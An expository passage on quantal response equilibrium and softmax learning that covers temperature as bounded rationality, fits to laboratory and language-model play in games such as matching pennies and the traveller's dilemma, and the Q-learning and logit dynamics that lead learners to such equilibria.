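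Suppose row's prize for matching rises but p does not. Column, who wants to mismatch, then has no reason to play the first action less often, so q does not fall. Row now gets a larger prize for matching against an opponent who plays the first action at least as often as before, so row must play the first action more often. This contradicts the assumption, so p must rise, and q falls in response.

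The effect fades at high precision because column becomes very sensitive to imbalance in row's play. A p slightly above 0.5 then pushes q down to almost 0.2, where row's two actions earn nearly the same.

### Rescaling payoffs

Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number does not affect how that player ranks the actions, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. But the QRE changes, because this scaling is equivalent to dividing that player's T by the same number.

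The odd-looking payoffs in the Ochs game come from a rescaling of this kind. Turocy shows that row's original payoffs were 4 and 1, and column's were 1 and 1. McKelvey and Palfrey multiplied row's by 0.2785 and column's by 1.1141 to express them in 1982 US cents. The multipliers differ because the two players had different exchange rates in the experiment. With the original payoffs, the Nash equilibrium is still (0.5, 0.2), but the QRE at precision 1 is (0.722, 0.391) instead of (0.587, 0.452). Comparing temperatures across games therefore requires a common payoff scale.

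### When the two concepts coincide

In a QRE at positive temperature, players give every action positive probability. If the QRE is also a Nash equilibrium, all of a player's actions must have the same expected payoff, and softmax gives actions with equal payoffs equal probability. So a Nash equilibrium is also a QRE if and only if every player mixes evenly over all their actions, and it is then a QRE at every positive temperature.

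In symmetric matching pennies, the standard example, the only QRE is the even mix that is also the Nash equilibrium, whether T is 0.01 or 100. Goeree and colleagues (2005) point out that the same holds for any response rule with the properties listed above. A researcher who studied softmax learners only in this game could easily and wrongly conclude that exploration does not affect where they settle. Changing a single payoff, as in the Ochs game, makes the QRE differ from the Nash equilibrium.

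In the volunteer's dilemma, which Goeree and colleagues discuss in their 2018 primer, Nash equilibrium and QRE can agree for a small group but give opposite predictions about what happens as the group grows. Everyone in a group receives 0.8 if at least one member volunteers, and each volunteer pays 0.2. The equilibria compared here are those in which all members behave alike. In a group of three, each member volunteers with probability 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium, so it is also a QRE, and nobody volunteers 12.5 per cent of the time. In a group of twelve, the Nash probability of volunteering is 0.118, and the chance that nobody volunteers rises to 22 per cent. The QRE probability at T = 0.09 is 0.196, and the chance that nobody volunteers falls from 12.5 to 7 per cent. In a QRE at a fixed temperature, each person's probability of volunteering has a positive lower limit, so somebody almost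 certainly volunteers in a very large group.

QRE is therefore not a refinement of Nash equilibrium, meaning a stricter test that keeps only some Nash equilibria. Some refinements also involve mistakes, such as Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand" criterion, which keeps equilibria that survive when players make errors of vanishing size. In a QRE, however, the errors have a definite size, and the resulting profile is usually not a Nash equilibrium. Which Nash equilibria the QRE approach as T falls to zero is a separate question.

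An equilibrium can be easier to reach if it does not have to be Nash. In *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) studied a family of learning rules whose rest points, among profiles that use every action, are exactly the Nash equilibria. An equilibrium is stable if learners who start nearby return to it. They proved that in some games no rule in the family makes a given mixed equilibrium stable. When they no longer required Nash equilibria to be rest points, they found a rule that can make a logit equilibrium stable in any game with smoothly varying payoffs.

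## Bounded rationality: what the temperature stands for and how well it fits observed play

The temperature of a softmax learner is a setting in its code. When economists fit the same formula to people's choices in experiments, they usually interpret the temperature as a measure of bounded rationality, meaning decision-making under limits of time, attention, information or computing power. Several different accounts of how the player chooses lead to exactly the same choice probabilities.

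### Three routes to the same formula

Under the exploration reading, the player knows which action looks best but sometimes takes another on purpose to keep its estimates up to date. The Q-learners of the earlier sections explore in this way. Softmax is then a design choice, and the designer could have used epsilon-greedy instead.

Under the shock reading, the player always takes the action that is best at that moment, but payoffs vary from one occasion to the next in ways an observer cannot see. Action i is worth r(i) + ε(i), where ε(i) is a random shock. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2002) gives the distribution of shocks that produces softmax. The shocks are independent, and each is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x/T − γ)). This is an extreme-value distribution, and Euler's constant γ ≈ 0.577 sets its mean to zero.

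To derive softmax from it, suppose that the shock to action i is x, and write u for exp(−x/T − γ). Action i beats action j if the shock to j is below x + r(i) − r(j), which has probability exp(−u exp((r(j) − r(i))/T)). Multiplying these probabilities over all the other actions and averaging over x, which amounts to averaging over u with density e^(−u), gives

∫₀^∞ exp(−u Σⱼ exp((r(j) − r(i))/T)) du = 1 / Σⱼ exp((r(j) − r(i))/T).

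The right-hand side is the softmax probability of action i. The temperature now measures the size of the shocks, whose standard deviation is about 1.28T.

The temperature T can also be read as the weight on a penalty for precision. The player chooses the probabilities p(i) directly to maximise expected payoff minus a penalty of T Σ p(i) ln p(i). The penalty is lowest for an even mix over the n actions and is T ln n higher for a pure strategy. Maximising this objective is the same as minimising free energy, so the result is again softmax.

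### Why choices alone cannot separate shocks from costs

Hofbauer and Sandholm's Theorem 2.1 extends this equivalence far beyond softmax. Take any joint distribution of shocks that has a positive density everywhere and makes the choice probabilities vary smoothly with the payoffs. The theorem guarantees a cost function V such that, for every set of payoffs r, the player's choice probabilities are those that maximise

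Σ p(i) r(i) − V(p).

V depends on the distribution of the shocks but not on the payoffs. It is strictly convex, and it becomes infinitely steep as any probability approaches zero, so every action has a positive probability of being chosen.

The proof first shows that a small rise in the payoff of action j lowers the probability of action i by as much as the same rise in the payoff of i lowers the probability of j. The two effects are equal because both occur only on occasions when the two actions are almost tied for best. Because of this symmetry, the choice probabilities are the slopes of a single convex function W(r), which is the average payoff, shocks included, of a player who always picks the best action. The cost V(p) is the Legendre transform of W, the largest value of Σ p(i) r(i) − W(r) over all payoffs r. For softmax, W is T ln Σ exp(r(i)/T), the minimum free energy with its sign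 reversed, and V is T Σ p(i) ln p(i).

An experimenter therefore cannot tell a player with random shocks from one with the matching costs, no matter how many choices are recorded or how the payoffs are varied. Hofbauer and Sandholm show, however, that with four or more actions, no distribution of shocks reproduces the choices of a player with cost −Σ ln p(i), so choices could in principle rule out shocks. They cannot rule out shocks for a softmax player, because either shocks or costs can produce softmax choices.

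A program that explores by softmax at the same temperature would produce the same choices as someone limited by the effort of thinking. Other evidence can help distinguish them. For example, an explorer has no reason to explore in a round it knows is the last, and someone limited by the effort of thinking should become more precise when given a calculator.

### What depends on the reading

The readings differ in who could lower the temperature, what that would cost, and whether entropy is worth anything to the player. The table compares them using the earlier example of two actions with payoffs of 1 and 0 at T = 0.5, where the player takes the better action with probability 0.881. It splits the shock reading in two because a shock can be either a real change in an action's value to the player or a misperception of that value. For the cost reading, it sets the cost of the even mix to zero.

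| Reading | Who could lower T, and at what price | Value of the softmax strategy | Value of always taking the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The designer, by giving up information about other actions | 0.881, plus later benefits of the information | 1 |
| Real shocks | Nobody, without changing what the player wants | 1.063 | 1 |
| Misperceptions | Anyone who can supply better information or training | 0.881 | 1 |
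| Cost of precision | Anyone who can make careful choice cheaper | 0.717 | 0.653 |

Entropy counts towards welfare if the shocks are real or if precision takes effort. With real shocks, the player takes the usually worse action exactly when it happens to be better, which adds 0.183 to the average payoff of 0.881. If precision takes effort, the player saves some by being imprecise. Forcing the player to take the usually better action every time would lower welfare in both cases, but would raise it if the shocks are misperceptions.

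Some people may also like to randomise. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, note that softmax also follows if players' enjoyment of randomising is proportional to the entropy of their strategy. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, cites some evidence that people value randomising. In an experiment where people had to choose between two lotteries, 29 per cent of them paid at least once to let a simulated coin toss decide.

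### Observers, habits and mistaken beliefs

In Wolpert's account, which takes its method from statistical physics, the temperature can be part of an outside observer's estimate rather than a trait of the player. The observer knows the other players' strategies and one player's average payoff, and wants to estimate that player's strategy without assuming anything more. Following the principle of maximum entropy, the observer picks the most spread-out strategy that fits the known average, which, as shown earlier, is a softmax strategy. The temperature is the value at which this strategy's average payoff equals the known one. Wolpert adds that the entropy term can naturally be interpreted as a cost of computation, but the inference doesn't depend on that interpretation.

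In information-cost models, the player can start from a habit instead of an even mix. If q is the habitual strategy and the player loses T in payoff for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, the best strategy is proportional to q(i) exp(r(i)/T). With payoffs of 1 and 0 at T = 0.5, a player who habitually takes the worse action 90 per cent of the time will take the better one with probability 0.451, compared with 0.881 for a player who starts from an even mix. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derived a formula of this kind for people who give up some utility to get information about their options. Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, develops a related model that weighs utility against the mental effort of departing from prior beliefs and habits.

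In all of this, the players still have correct beliefs about one another, as QRE requires. Hyland and co-authors dropped that requirement in *Free-Energy Equilibria* (2024). The agents in their paper minimise the divergence between what they expect to happen and what they prefer, using a model of the world that may be biased or wrong. The paper also compares the resulting equilibria with what the agents would do if they minimised free energy jointly.

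False beliefs can make the temperature estimated from players' behavior too high. In the prisoner's dilemma solved in the previous section, each player cooperates with probability 0.134 in the QRE at T = 1. If each player instead wrongly believes that the other always cooperates, each expects to gain 1 by defecting and cooperates with probability 0.269. An economist who assumed correct beliefs and fitted a QRE to this behavior would estimate a temperature of 1.73, although the players' actual temperature is 1.

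### What "approximate" means in a free energy principle for games

In *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about free energy. They propose a "Game-Theoretic Free Energy Principle", which states that the stationary points of a collective free energy correspond to approximate Nash equilibria. Each coalition, or subset of the agents, has an energy E. The collective free energy is defined for a probability distribution over coalitions, and it is lowest when each coalition's probability is proportional to exp(−E/T).

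"Approximate" means that no agent can lower its expected free energy by more than a small amount ε if it alone changes its policy. Bouchaffra and colleagues state that ε shrinks at least in proportion to T. Like the bound T ln n on exploitability, this bound would limit how much an agent could gain, but not how far its behavior is from a Nash equilibrium.

Their proof does not establish even this much in general. Because the distribution minimises the collective free energy, a change by one agent cannot lower the collective energy by more than T ln 2. But ε concerns the agent's own free energy, and the proof never connects the two. The connection fails in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1. Let the coalition be the set of players who cooperate, and let its energy be minus the total payoff. As T falls to zero, the distribution concentrates on mutual cooperation, where the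 total payoff is highest. Either player could then raise their own payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, so the possible gain approaches 2 instead of zero.

The bound does hold if each agent's gain from a change always equals the resulting fall in collective energy. The paper's simulations measure how an agent's influence varies with the precision of its observations, so they do not test the equilibrium claim. Another paper, *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), already uses the theorem to justify removing attention heads, which are components of a language model, on the grounds that this barely disturbs the equilibrium.

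### People in asymmetric matching pennies

McKelvey and Palfrey tested QRE on data from Jack Ochs's laboratory experiment with asymmetric matching pennies (the previous section gives the game's computed equilibria). In the first 16 of 52 periods, row players chose their first action with frequency 0.527, and column players chose theirs with frequency 0.366. Gambit fits a QRE to these data by maximum likelihood, choosing the temperature that makes the observed choices most probable. The fitted frequencies are 0.616 and 0.383, at a precision of 1.85, while the Nash equilibrium frequencies are 0.5 and 0.2.

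The QRE prediction is close for the column player but overshoots for the row player, where the Nash prediction is closer. Overall, the fitted QRE fits this block best, and Nash equilibrium fits it worse than uniformly random play does. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the observed pairs of choices is 0.255 for QRE, 0.250 for random play and 0.241 for Nash equilibrium. The highest possible value for any model with constant, independent frequencies is 0.260.

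Bland and Turocy repeated the fit for all four blocks of periods and got a very slightly different result for the first. They also tried a second method, which takes the opponents' observed frequencies as given and fits each player's softmax response to them.

| Periods | Observed (row, column) | Fitted QRE (row, column) | Precision | Precision by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 0.615, 0.383 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
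| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 0.610, 0.405 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 0.614, 0.301 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | 0.500, 0.200 | infinite | 0 |

In periods 33–48 the fit is almost exact. For the last block, the first method gives infinite precision, but the second gives zero, which would mean completely random choice. The estimates conflict because each role played its better-paying action less than half the time. The second method treats play as a noisy response to payoffs, so it gives the lowest possible precision. The first gives infinite precision because the Nash equilibrium is the point on the QRE path that fits the observed frequencies best. That estimate therefore does not show that experience had removed the players' errors.

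The players had not become better at responding to each other either. Given the observed frequencies, switching to a best response would have gained the row player 0.055 per play and the column player 0.074 in periods 33–48, and 0.065 and 0.072 in periods 49–52. A fitted temperature summarises where behavior lies on the QRE path, and it can fall to zero without exploitability falling.

The fit is similarly mixed in the first of the twelve games that Selten and Chmura published in 2008. The Nash equilibrium is 0.091 for row and 0.909 for column, and people played 0.079 and 0.690. At the precision of 1.23 that Bland and Turocy estimate, the QRE is about 0.038 and 0.671, which is much closer than Nash to observed play for column but further from it for row.

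### The traveller's dilemma

Stronger support comes from the traveller's dilemma, a game in which people's behavior changes greatly with the stakes although the Nash equilibrium stays the same. An airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a value. Both receive the lower of the two claims. The owner who claimed less also receives a bonus R, and the other pays a penalty of R. Each traveller wants to undercut the other by one cent, so for any R above one cent the only Nash equilibrium is for both to make the lowest claim allowed.

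In *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt (1999) had people play repeatedly with claims between 80 and 200 cents. Claims fell towards the equilibrium of 80 when the penalty was 50 or 80 cents, but rose towards 200 when it was 5 or 10 cents. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) found the same pattern when people played only once with claims between 180 and 300 cents. The average claim was 201 cents when the penalty was 180, and 280 cents when it was 5.

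The softmax rule explains why R matters. If the other traveller claims 200, claiming 199 instead gains R − 1. At a temperature of 8 cents, a gain of 4 cents makes 199 only 1.6 times as likely as 200, while a gain of 79 cents makes it more than 19,000 times as likely. When R is small, noise therefore keeps some claims well above the minimum, which makes high claims more profitable for the other traveller, as in the pricing game of the previous section.

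### Whether any behavior could contradict QRE

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that QRE can fit any pattern of behavior in any game if the modeller is free to choose the distribution of the shocks. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence for QRE when the modeller has that freedom.

For example, suppose one action pays 1 and another pays 0. The worse action also receives a shock of +1.2 nine times out of ten and −10.8 otherwise, while the better action receives none. The shock averages zero, but the worse action has the higher total payoff 90 per cent of the time. Different shocks could produce any other frequency. Blurring the shocks slightly makes their distribution smooth and barely changes the result.

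Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had responded to an earlier draft in 2005 with regular QRE, which places conditions directly on players' choice probabilities rather than on the shocks. These probabilities must be continuous and positive, an action's probability must rise with its payoff, and better actions must be more likely than worse ones. The shock in the example produces choice probabilities that violate the last condition.

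These conditions restrict play even without the softmax formula. In the Ochs game, row must favor its first action if column plays its own first action more than 20 per cent of the time, and column must play its first action less than half the time if row favors its first. Together, they require row to play its first action with a frequency above 0.5 and column with a frequency between 0.2 and 0.5, which rules out 85 per cent of all possible pairs of frequencies. The first three blocks of data meet both requirements. The last block does not, because row's frequency is 0.455, but it covers only four periods and chance could easily account for the difference.

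The reply rebuts the charge that QRE is empty, but it requires an extra assumption about errors. The softmax version adds further assumptions, so its predictions are more specific. It is easiest to refute when a single temperature has to fit several games or several payoff levels, as in the traveller's dilemma.

Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, raised the different problem that researchers pool the choices of varied players and treat them as identical. Suppose half of a population has a precision of 4 and the other half chooses at random. With payoffs of 1 and 0, the population chooses the better action with a frequency of 0.741. A single softmax player would need a precision of 1.05 to match this, far below the population average of 2. If the payoff of 1 rises to 2, the fitted player's frequency rises to 0.891, but the population's rises only to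 0.750. The fitted temperature therefore describes nobody in the population and does not predict the population's choices under the new payoffs.

### Language models as players

Researchers have recently fitted the same models to language models. "Temperature" is ambiguous here, because a language model also has a sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word or part of a word.

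Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, estimated precision in a bluffing game. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides how high the opponent's claim must be to challenge it. For the five language models with usable data, the estimates ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini, which correspond to temperatures of 1.89 and 0.90 points.

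These temperatures predicted little, since a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted held-out choices at least as well as QRE did. The estimation formula also used different payoffs from the game the models played. All the models ran at a sampling temperature of 1, and the data cannot separate the effect of that setting from the models' sensitivity to payoffs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the estimated precision was practically zero, which implies cooperating half the time, but the models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also withdrew estimates from their first version because they had fitted some of them to default moves that the software inserted when a model returned no answer.

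*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) compares people with language models in the twelve Selten–Chmura games, using a larger data set of 201,600 one-shot decisions from six models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Zhao and colleagues fitted a separate precision to each game and pairing, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed outcomes and the fitted QRE. It averaged 0.009 for people and 0.243 for pairs of language models. In terms of the geometric mean used above, the fitted QRE gave the observed outcomes about 1 per cent less probability than a perfect fit would for people, and about 22 per cent less for language models. Their own equilibrium concept, which has more parameters and allows the players' choices to be correlated, reduced the average divergence for language models only to 0.235. These figures measure how well each concept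 describes the data it was fitted to, not how well it predicts new play.

Some studies drop the requirement that players respond to each other's actual strategies. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) combines noisy choice with a distribution of reasoning depths, so shallow reasoning need not be treated as noise. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, measured how four open-weight models respond to payoffs across 144 two-by-two games, assuming that each model expects its opponent to choose at random. Three of the models were about twice as sensitive to payoff differences as people, which corresponds to about half the temperature. The fourth, GPT-OSS, which reasons before answering, was in the human range. Its choices still looked more strategic than the others', so payoff sensitivity is distinct from depth of reasoning.

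Foster's experiment shows most clearly how a softmax explanation can fail. Six models played asymmetric matching pennies, in which the row player chooses the first action half the time at Nash equilibrium, whatever their own prize. When the prize was largest and the models could reason first, they chose that action in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. People chose it 96 per cent of the time in Goeree and Holt's version. This looks like the own-payoff effect that made QRE attractive, but three further findings count against a softmax explanation.

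The size of the stakes hardly mattered. Foster multiplied all the hypothetical prizes by 10 and by 100, and no tenfold increase changed a model's average frequency by more than 4.4 percentage points. If the temperature were fixed in dollars and the opponent's behavior stayed the same, a tenfold increase would raise a softmax probability of 0.7 to 0.9998.

The models also hardly mixed. In the symmetric version of the game, all 1,440 replies from Gemma 4 in the row role picked whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the pooled frequency was exactly 50 per cent, as both Nash equilibrium and QRE predict. This is an extreme case of Golman's problem, with different prompts in place of different people.

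Some models lost the own-payoff effect when they could request random numbers. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used them in most decisions, and the size of their own prize then barely affected their play in the row role. Without random numbers, Haiku often worked out the equilibrium mix in its reasoning for the column role, then argued for one action. Part of the departure from Nash equilibrium therefore came from difficulty in carrying out a mixed strategy. The softmax formula cannot represent that difficulty at any value of T.

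## How the learning rules move: Q-learning and logit dynamics

Softmax learners can stop at a quantal response equilibrium, but its definition does not guarantee that they reach one. Whether they do depends on how their strategies change over time. Two differential equations describe these changes, one for Q-learning and one for stochastic fictitious play, both common learning rules. In stochastic fictitious play, players respond noisily to the record of their opponents' past choices.

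### From the Q-update to an equation of motion

Take the update Q(i) := Q(i) + α[r(i) − Q(i)], which applies when the discount factor is zero, so that future rewards carry no weight. Kianercy and Galstyan divide time into short intervals, let the agent sample its actions within each one, and apply the update at the end with the average rewards. As the intervals shrink, the update becomes

dQ(i)/dt = α [r(i) − Q(i)],

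where r(i) is the expected payoff of action i against the opponents' current strategies. Differentiating the softmax rule with respect to time gives

dx(i)/dt = (x(i)/T) [dQ(i)/dt − Σₖ x(k) dQ(k)/dt],

so an action becomes more likely when its estimate rises faster than the average estimate. To combine the two equations, solve the softmax rule for the estimates: Q(i) = T ln x(i) + T ln Z. The last term is the same for every action and cancels. With time measured in units of T/α updates, the result is

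dx(i)/dt = x(i) [r(i) − r̄] − T x(i) [ln x(i) − Σₖ x(k) ln x(k)],

where r̄ is the player's average payoff. These are the smooth Q-learning dynamics. The estimates have dropped out, so the players' current strategies alone determine where they go next.

The first term is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, under which actions that earn more than average become more common. The second term favors rare actions. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, show that if all payoffs are equal, so that only the second term acts, entropy rises until the player chooses every action with equal probability.

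In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, suppose T = 1 and both players cooperate with probability 0.1. The payoff term lowers this probability by 0.099 per unit of time and the entropy term raises it by 0.198, so the probability rises. At a probability of 0.5, the entropy term is zero and the payoff term lowers the probability by 0.375 per unit of time. The two terms balance when the probability is 0.227.

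### Where the motion stops

If every action has positive probability, the strategy is at rest only when r(i) − T ln x(i) is the same for every action. Then x(i) is proportional to exp(r(i)/T), which is the condition for a QRE. Conversely, every QRE is a rest point. The interior rest points are therefore exactly the QRE, as Leonardos and colleagues found.

The dynamics also have rest points on the boundary, where some actions have probability zero. Both terms of the equation contain the factor x(i), so an action with probability zero stays at zero. Every pure profile is therefore a rest point. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) shows that the rest points are exactly the QRE of the game and of all the smaller games formed by deleting actions. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore a rest point, although it is neither a Nash equilibrium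 nor a QRE of the full game.

A softmax learner cannot start at a point where an action has probability zero, because that would require an infinite difference between its estimates. If it starts nearby, it moves away. Dividing the equation by x(i) gives the growth rate of action i's probability, which contains the term −T ln x(i). This term grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, while payoffs stay bounded. At T = 1 and a probability of one in a million, it is 13.8, far more than any payoff disadvantage in the prisoner's dilemma. At T = 0 the term disappears, and a boundary point such as mutual defection can attract the players.

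The same conclusion follows from the estimates. Each is a running average of payoffs, so in the long run a player's estimates can differ by at most D, the gap between that player's highest and lowest payoffs. With n actions, no probability can then stay below 1/(1 + (n − 1)exp(D/T)). In the prisoner's dilemma D is 5, so this lower limit is 0.0067 at T = 1 but only about two in a billion at T = 0.25. The boundary repels at any positive temperature, but at a low one the players may settle extremely close to it.

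### Stochastic fictitious play and the logit dynamics

Stochastic fictitious play adds a new random shock to each action's payoff in every round of fictitious play. If the shocks have the extreme-value distribution described earlier, the player's choice probabilities are the softmax response to the frequencies of the opponents' past choices. The player must observe the opponents' actions and know what each of its own actions would earn against them, whereas a Q-learner needs only its own rewards.

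Let z(t) be the vector of frequencies with which a player has chosen each action in the first t rounds. The next choice changes it by

z(t+1) − z(t) = [choice in round t+1 − z(t)] / (t+1),

where the choice is a vector with a 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. The expected value of the choice is the softmax response, so the frequencies move on average towards that response, in steps that shrink as the record grows. Hofbauer and Sandholm absorb the factor 1/(t+1) into the unit of time and obtain

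dx/dt = s − x,

where x now stands for the frequencies and s for the softmax response to the opponents' frequencies. These are the logit dynamics. One unit of time corresponds to multiplying the number of rounds by e, so it takes the players from round 100 to round 272, or from round 1,000 to round 2,718.

Even with shrinking steps, a random process may not settle where its average motion does. Hofbauer and Sandholm give the example of a motion that runs clockwise around a circle and, without randomness, always ends at the same point. A random process with the same average motion can jump just past that point and begin another lap, and it may do so forever. Their convergence proofs therefore account for every state to which the motion could return with the help of arbitrarily small jumps.

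### Same resting places, different paths

The logit dynamics stop only where x = s for every player, which is again the definition of a QRE. They have no rest points on the boundary, because s gives every action positive probability. The smooth Q-learning dynamics can be rewritten in a similar form:

d ln x(i)/dt = T [ln s(i) − ln x(i)] + c,

where c is the same for all of a player's actions. Q-learning thus moves the logarithms of the probabilities towards those of the softmax response, while the logit dynamics move the probabilities themselves.

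The difference is largest near the boundary. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma start by cooperating with probability 0.999, at T = 1. This probability converges to 0.227 under both rules, but after one unit of time it is 0.47 under the logit dynamics and 0.79 under Q-learning. Q-learning is slower because each player starts with a large difference between its estimates for the two actions, and its choices hardly change until most of that difference is gone.

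The two rules are more alike near a QRE. Let the matrix S describe how a small change in the payoff estimates changes the strategies, and R how a small change in the strategies changes the payoffs. If all the players learn at the same rate, small deviations grow or shrink according to the eigenvalues of RS − I under Q-learning and SR − I under the logit dynamics, where I is the identity matrix. RS and SR have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so a QRE that is stable by this test under one rule is also stable under the other.

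When players learn at different rates, an equilibrium can be stable under Q-learning but unstable under the logit dynamics. In a three-player version of matching pennies, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. Each player wins or loses 1, and it is a QRE for everyone to choose heads and tails with equal probability. At T = 0.4, this equilibrium is unstable under the logit dynamics and under Q-learning with equal learning rates. If one player learns ten times as fast as the other two, the equilibrium becomes stable under Q-learning.

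The smooth Q-learning equation can hide such a difference because its time unit is T/α. Using the same time unit for players with different temperatures assumes that their learning rates are proportional to their temperatures. The eigenvalue test also covers only small deviations, so each rule needs a separate proof of what happens when players start far from equilibrium.

### Why exploration rules out cycles in the smallest games

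For a game with two players and n actions each, Kianercy and Galstyan describe the row player's strategy by the n − 1 log-odds u(k) = ln[x(k+1)/x(1)], and the column player's by similar quantities v(k). In these coordinates the smooth Q-learning dynamics become

du(k)/dt = [r(k+1) − r(1)] − T_X u(k),

where T_X is the row player's temperature. The payoff difference depends only on the column player's strategy. When u(k) rises by a small amount, its own rate of change therefore falls by exactly T_X times that amount. The same is true for the column player with temperature T_Y.

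By Liouville's formula, as a cloud of starting points moves under the dynamics, its volume changes at a relative rate equal to the sum of these self-effects, −(T_X + T_Y)(n − 1). The volume shrinks exponentially if either temperature is positive and stays constant if both are zero. With two actions and both temperatures at 1, it halves about every 0.35 units of time.

With two actions each, the state of the game is a point (u, v) in a plane. A path cannot close on itself in a loop if every area shrinks. Only one path passes through each point, so no other path could cross the loop, and the region inside would flow onto itself and keep its area. The same argument excludes loops made of several rest points and the paths that connect them. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, if the number of rest points is finite, a path that stays in a bounded part of the plane must either converge to a rest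 point or approach one of these kinds of loop. The players' log-odds stay bounded because payoffs are bounded, so every path converges to a QRE. Kianercy and Galstyan outlined the argument, and Yang and colleagues proved it formally. The logit dynamics also shrink areas, at a rate of 2 at any temperature, so the same argument rules out loops there.

Convergence can be very slow. In ordinary matching pennies at T = 0.01, each turn around the equilibrium brings the players only about 6 per cent closer to it. Kianercy and Galstyan believe that the permanent cycle reported in an earlier study was actually slow convergence of this kind.

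The argument does not carry over to larger games, because a loop in three or more dimensions encloses no volume. A cloud of points can shrink in volume while it spreads in some directions, as long as it contracts faster in others. In the three-player game at T = 0.4, with equal learning rates, deviations from even mixing grow at a rate of 0.1 in two directions and shrink at a rate of 1.4 in a third. The volume therefore shrinks at a rate of 1.2, even though the players spiral away from the equilibrium.

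Proving convergence in larger games therefore needs other arguments, such as the Lyapunov functions available for potential and zero-sum games. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) cites a proof that, in any finite game, the smooth Q-learning dynamics converge to a single QRE from every interior starting point if temperatures are high enough.

### Where the equation parts from the algorithm

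The derivation assumed that the agent updates all its estimates in every interval. Plain Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so the expected change in Q(i) per round is

α x(i) [r(i) − Q(i)].

The estimate for an action with a probability of 0.01 thus moves a hundred times more slowly than the equation assumes. The extra factor x(i) does not change where the estimates stop, but it changes their path and can change whether a rest point is stable. The policies alone also no longer determine the motion, because two learners with identical policies can have different estimates and move differently.

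Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013), in *Entropy-driven dynamics and robust learning procedures in games*, describe a fix that divides each update by the probability of the action taken. A rare action then gets few but large updates, so on average all the estimates move at the speed the equation requires. Goll and colleagues report that the first derivation of the equation for Q-learning, in 2003, made the assumption without stating it. In 2010, Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls traced the mismatch to the update frequencies and changed the algorithm to fit the equation. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning multiplies the learning rate by β/x(i), capped at 1, where β is a small constant. Because of the cap, the estimates for actions with a probability below β still move too slowly.

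Batch learning is another way to make the algorithm match the equation. The agents keep their policies fixed for K rounds and then update the estimate of every action they have tried, using its average reward. When K is large, each agent almost certainly tries every action, and the policies follow a discrete-time version of the equation. According to Goll and colleagues, Barfuss found good agreement with batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds but not with smaller ones. Garrido-Merchán also states that the equation is exact for frequency-adjusted Q-learning in the limit of small steps but only approximate for plain Q-learning.

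### A model of plain Q-learning

Goll and colleagues kept the algorithm and changed the equation. Their 2025 model replaces each random update by its average, including the factor x(i):

Q(i) := Q(i) + α x(i) [r(i) + γ maxₖ Q(k) − Q(i)],

where γ is the discount factor. For two players with two actions, it has to track four estimates instead of two probabilities. They tested it on the same prisoner's dilemma, mostly at T = 1 and α = 0.01. With γ = 0, both the model and the actual algorithm reach the QRE at 0.227, although not along the paths that the smooth equation predicts.

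With γ = 0.8, the smooth equation predicts convergence within a few hundred steps, while the algorithm ends up oscillating permanently. One pair of programs started with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48. They soon entered a phase, lasting about 70,000 steps, in which one cooperated about 27 per cent of the time and the other almost never did. The pair that started at 0.9 and 0.7, described earlier, first spent about two million steps in apparent mutual cooperation. Goll and colleagues call such phases metastable, meaning that they look like equilibria but eventually end.

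The discount factor γ matters even in a game with only one state. The term γ maxₖ Q(k) adds the same amount to the target of every action, and adding the same amount to every estimate leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If all the estimates moved together, the term would cancel, which is why γ does not appear in the smooth equation. In plain Q-learning, however, the estimates for frequent actions reflect this amount sooner than those for rare actions.

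In the lopsided phase, for example, accurate estimates for the program that almost always defects would be 10.4 for defection and 9.1 for cooperation, and it would then cooperate about 22 per cent of the time. But both estimates started near zero, and only the one for defection has risen close to its target. With a gap of 10 between them, the program cooperates about once in 22,000 rounds, and each time it does, its estimate for cooperation moves only 1 per cent of the way to its target.

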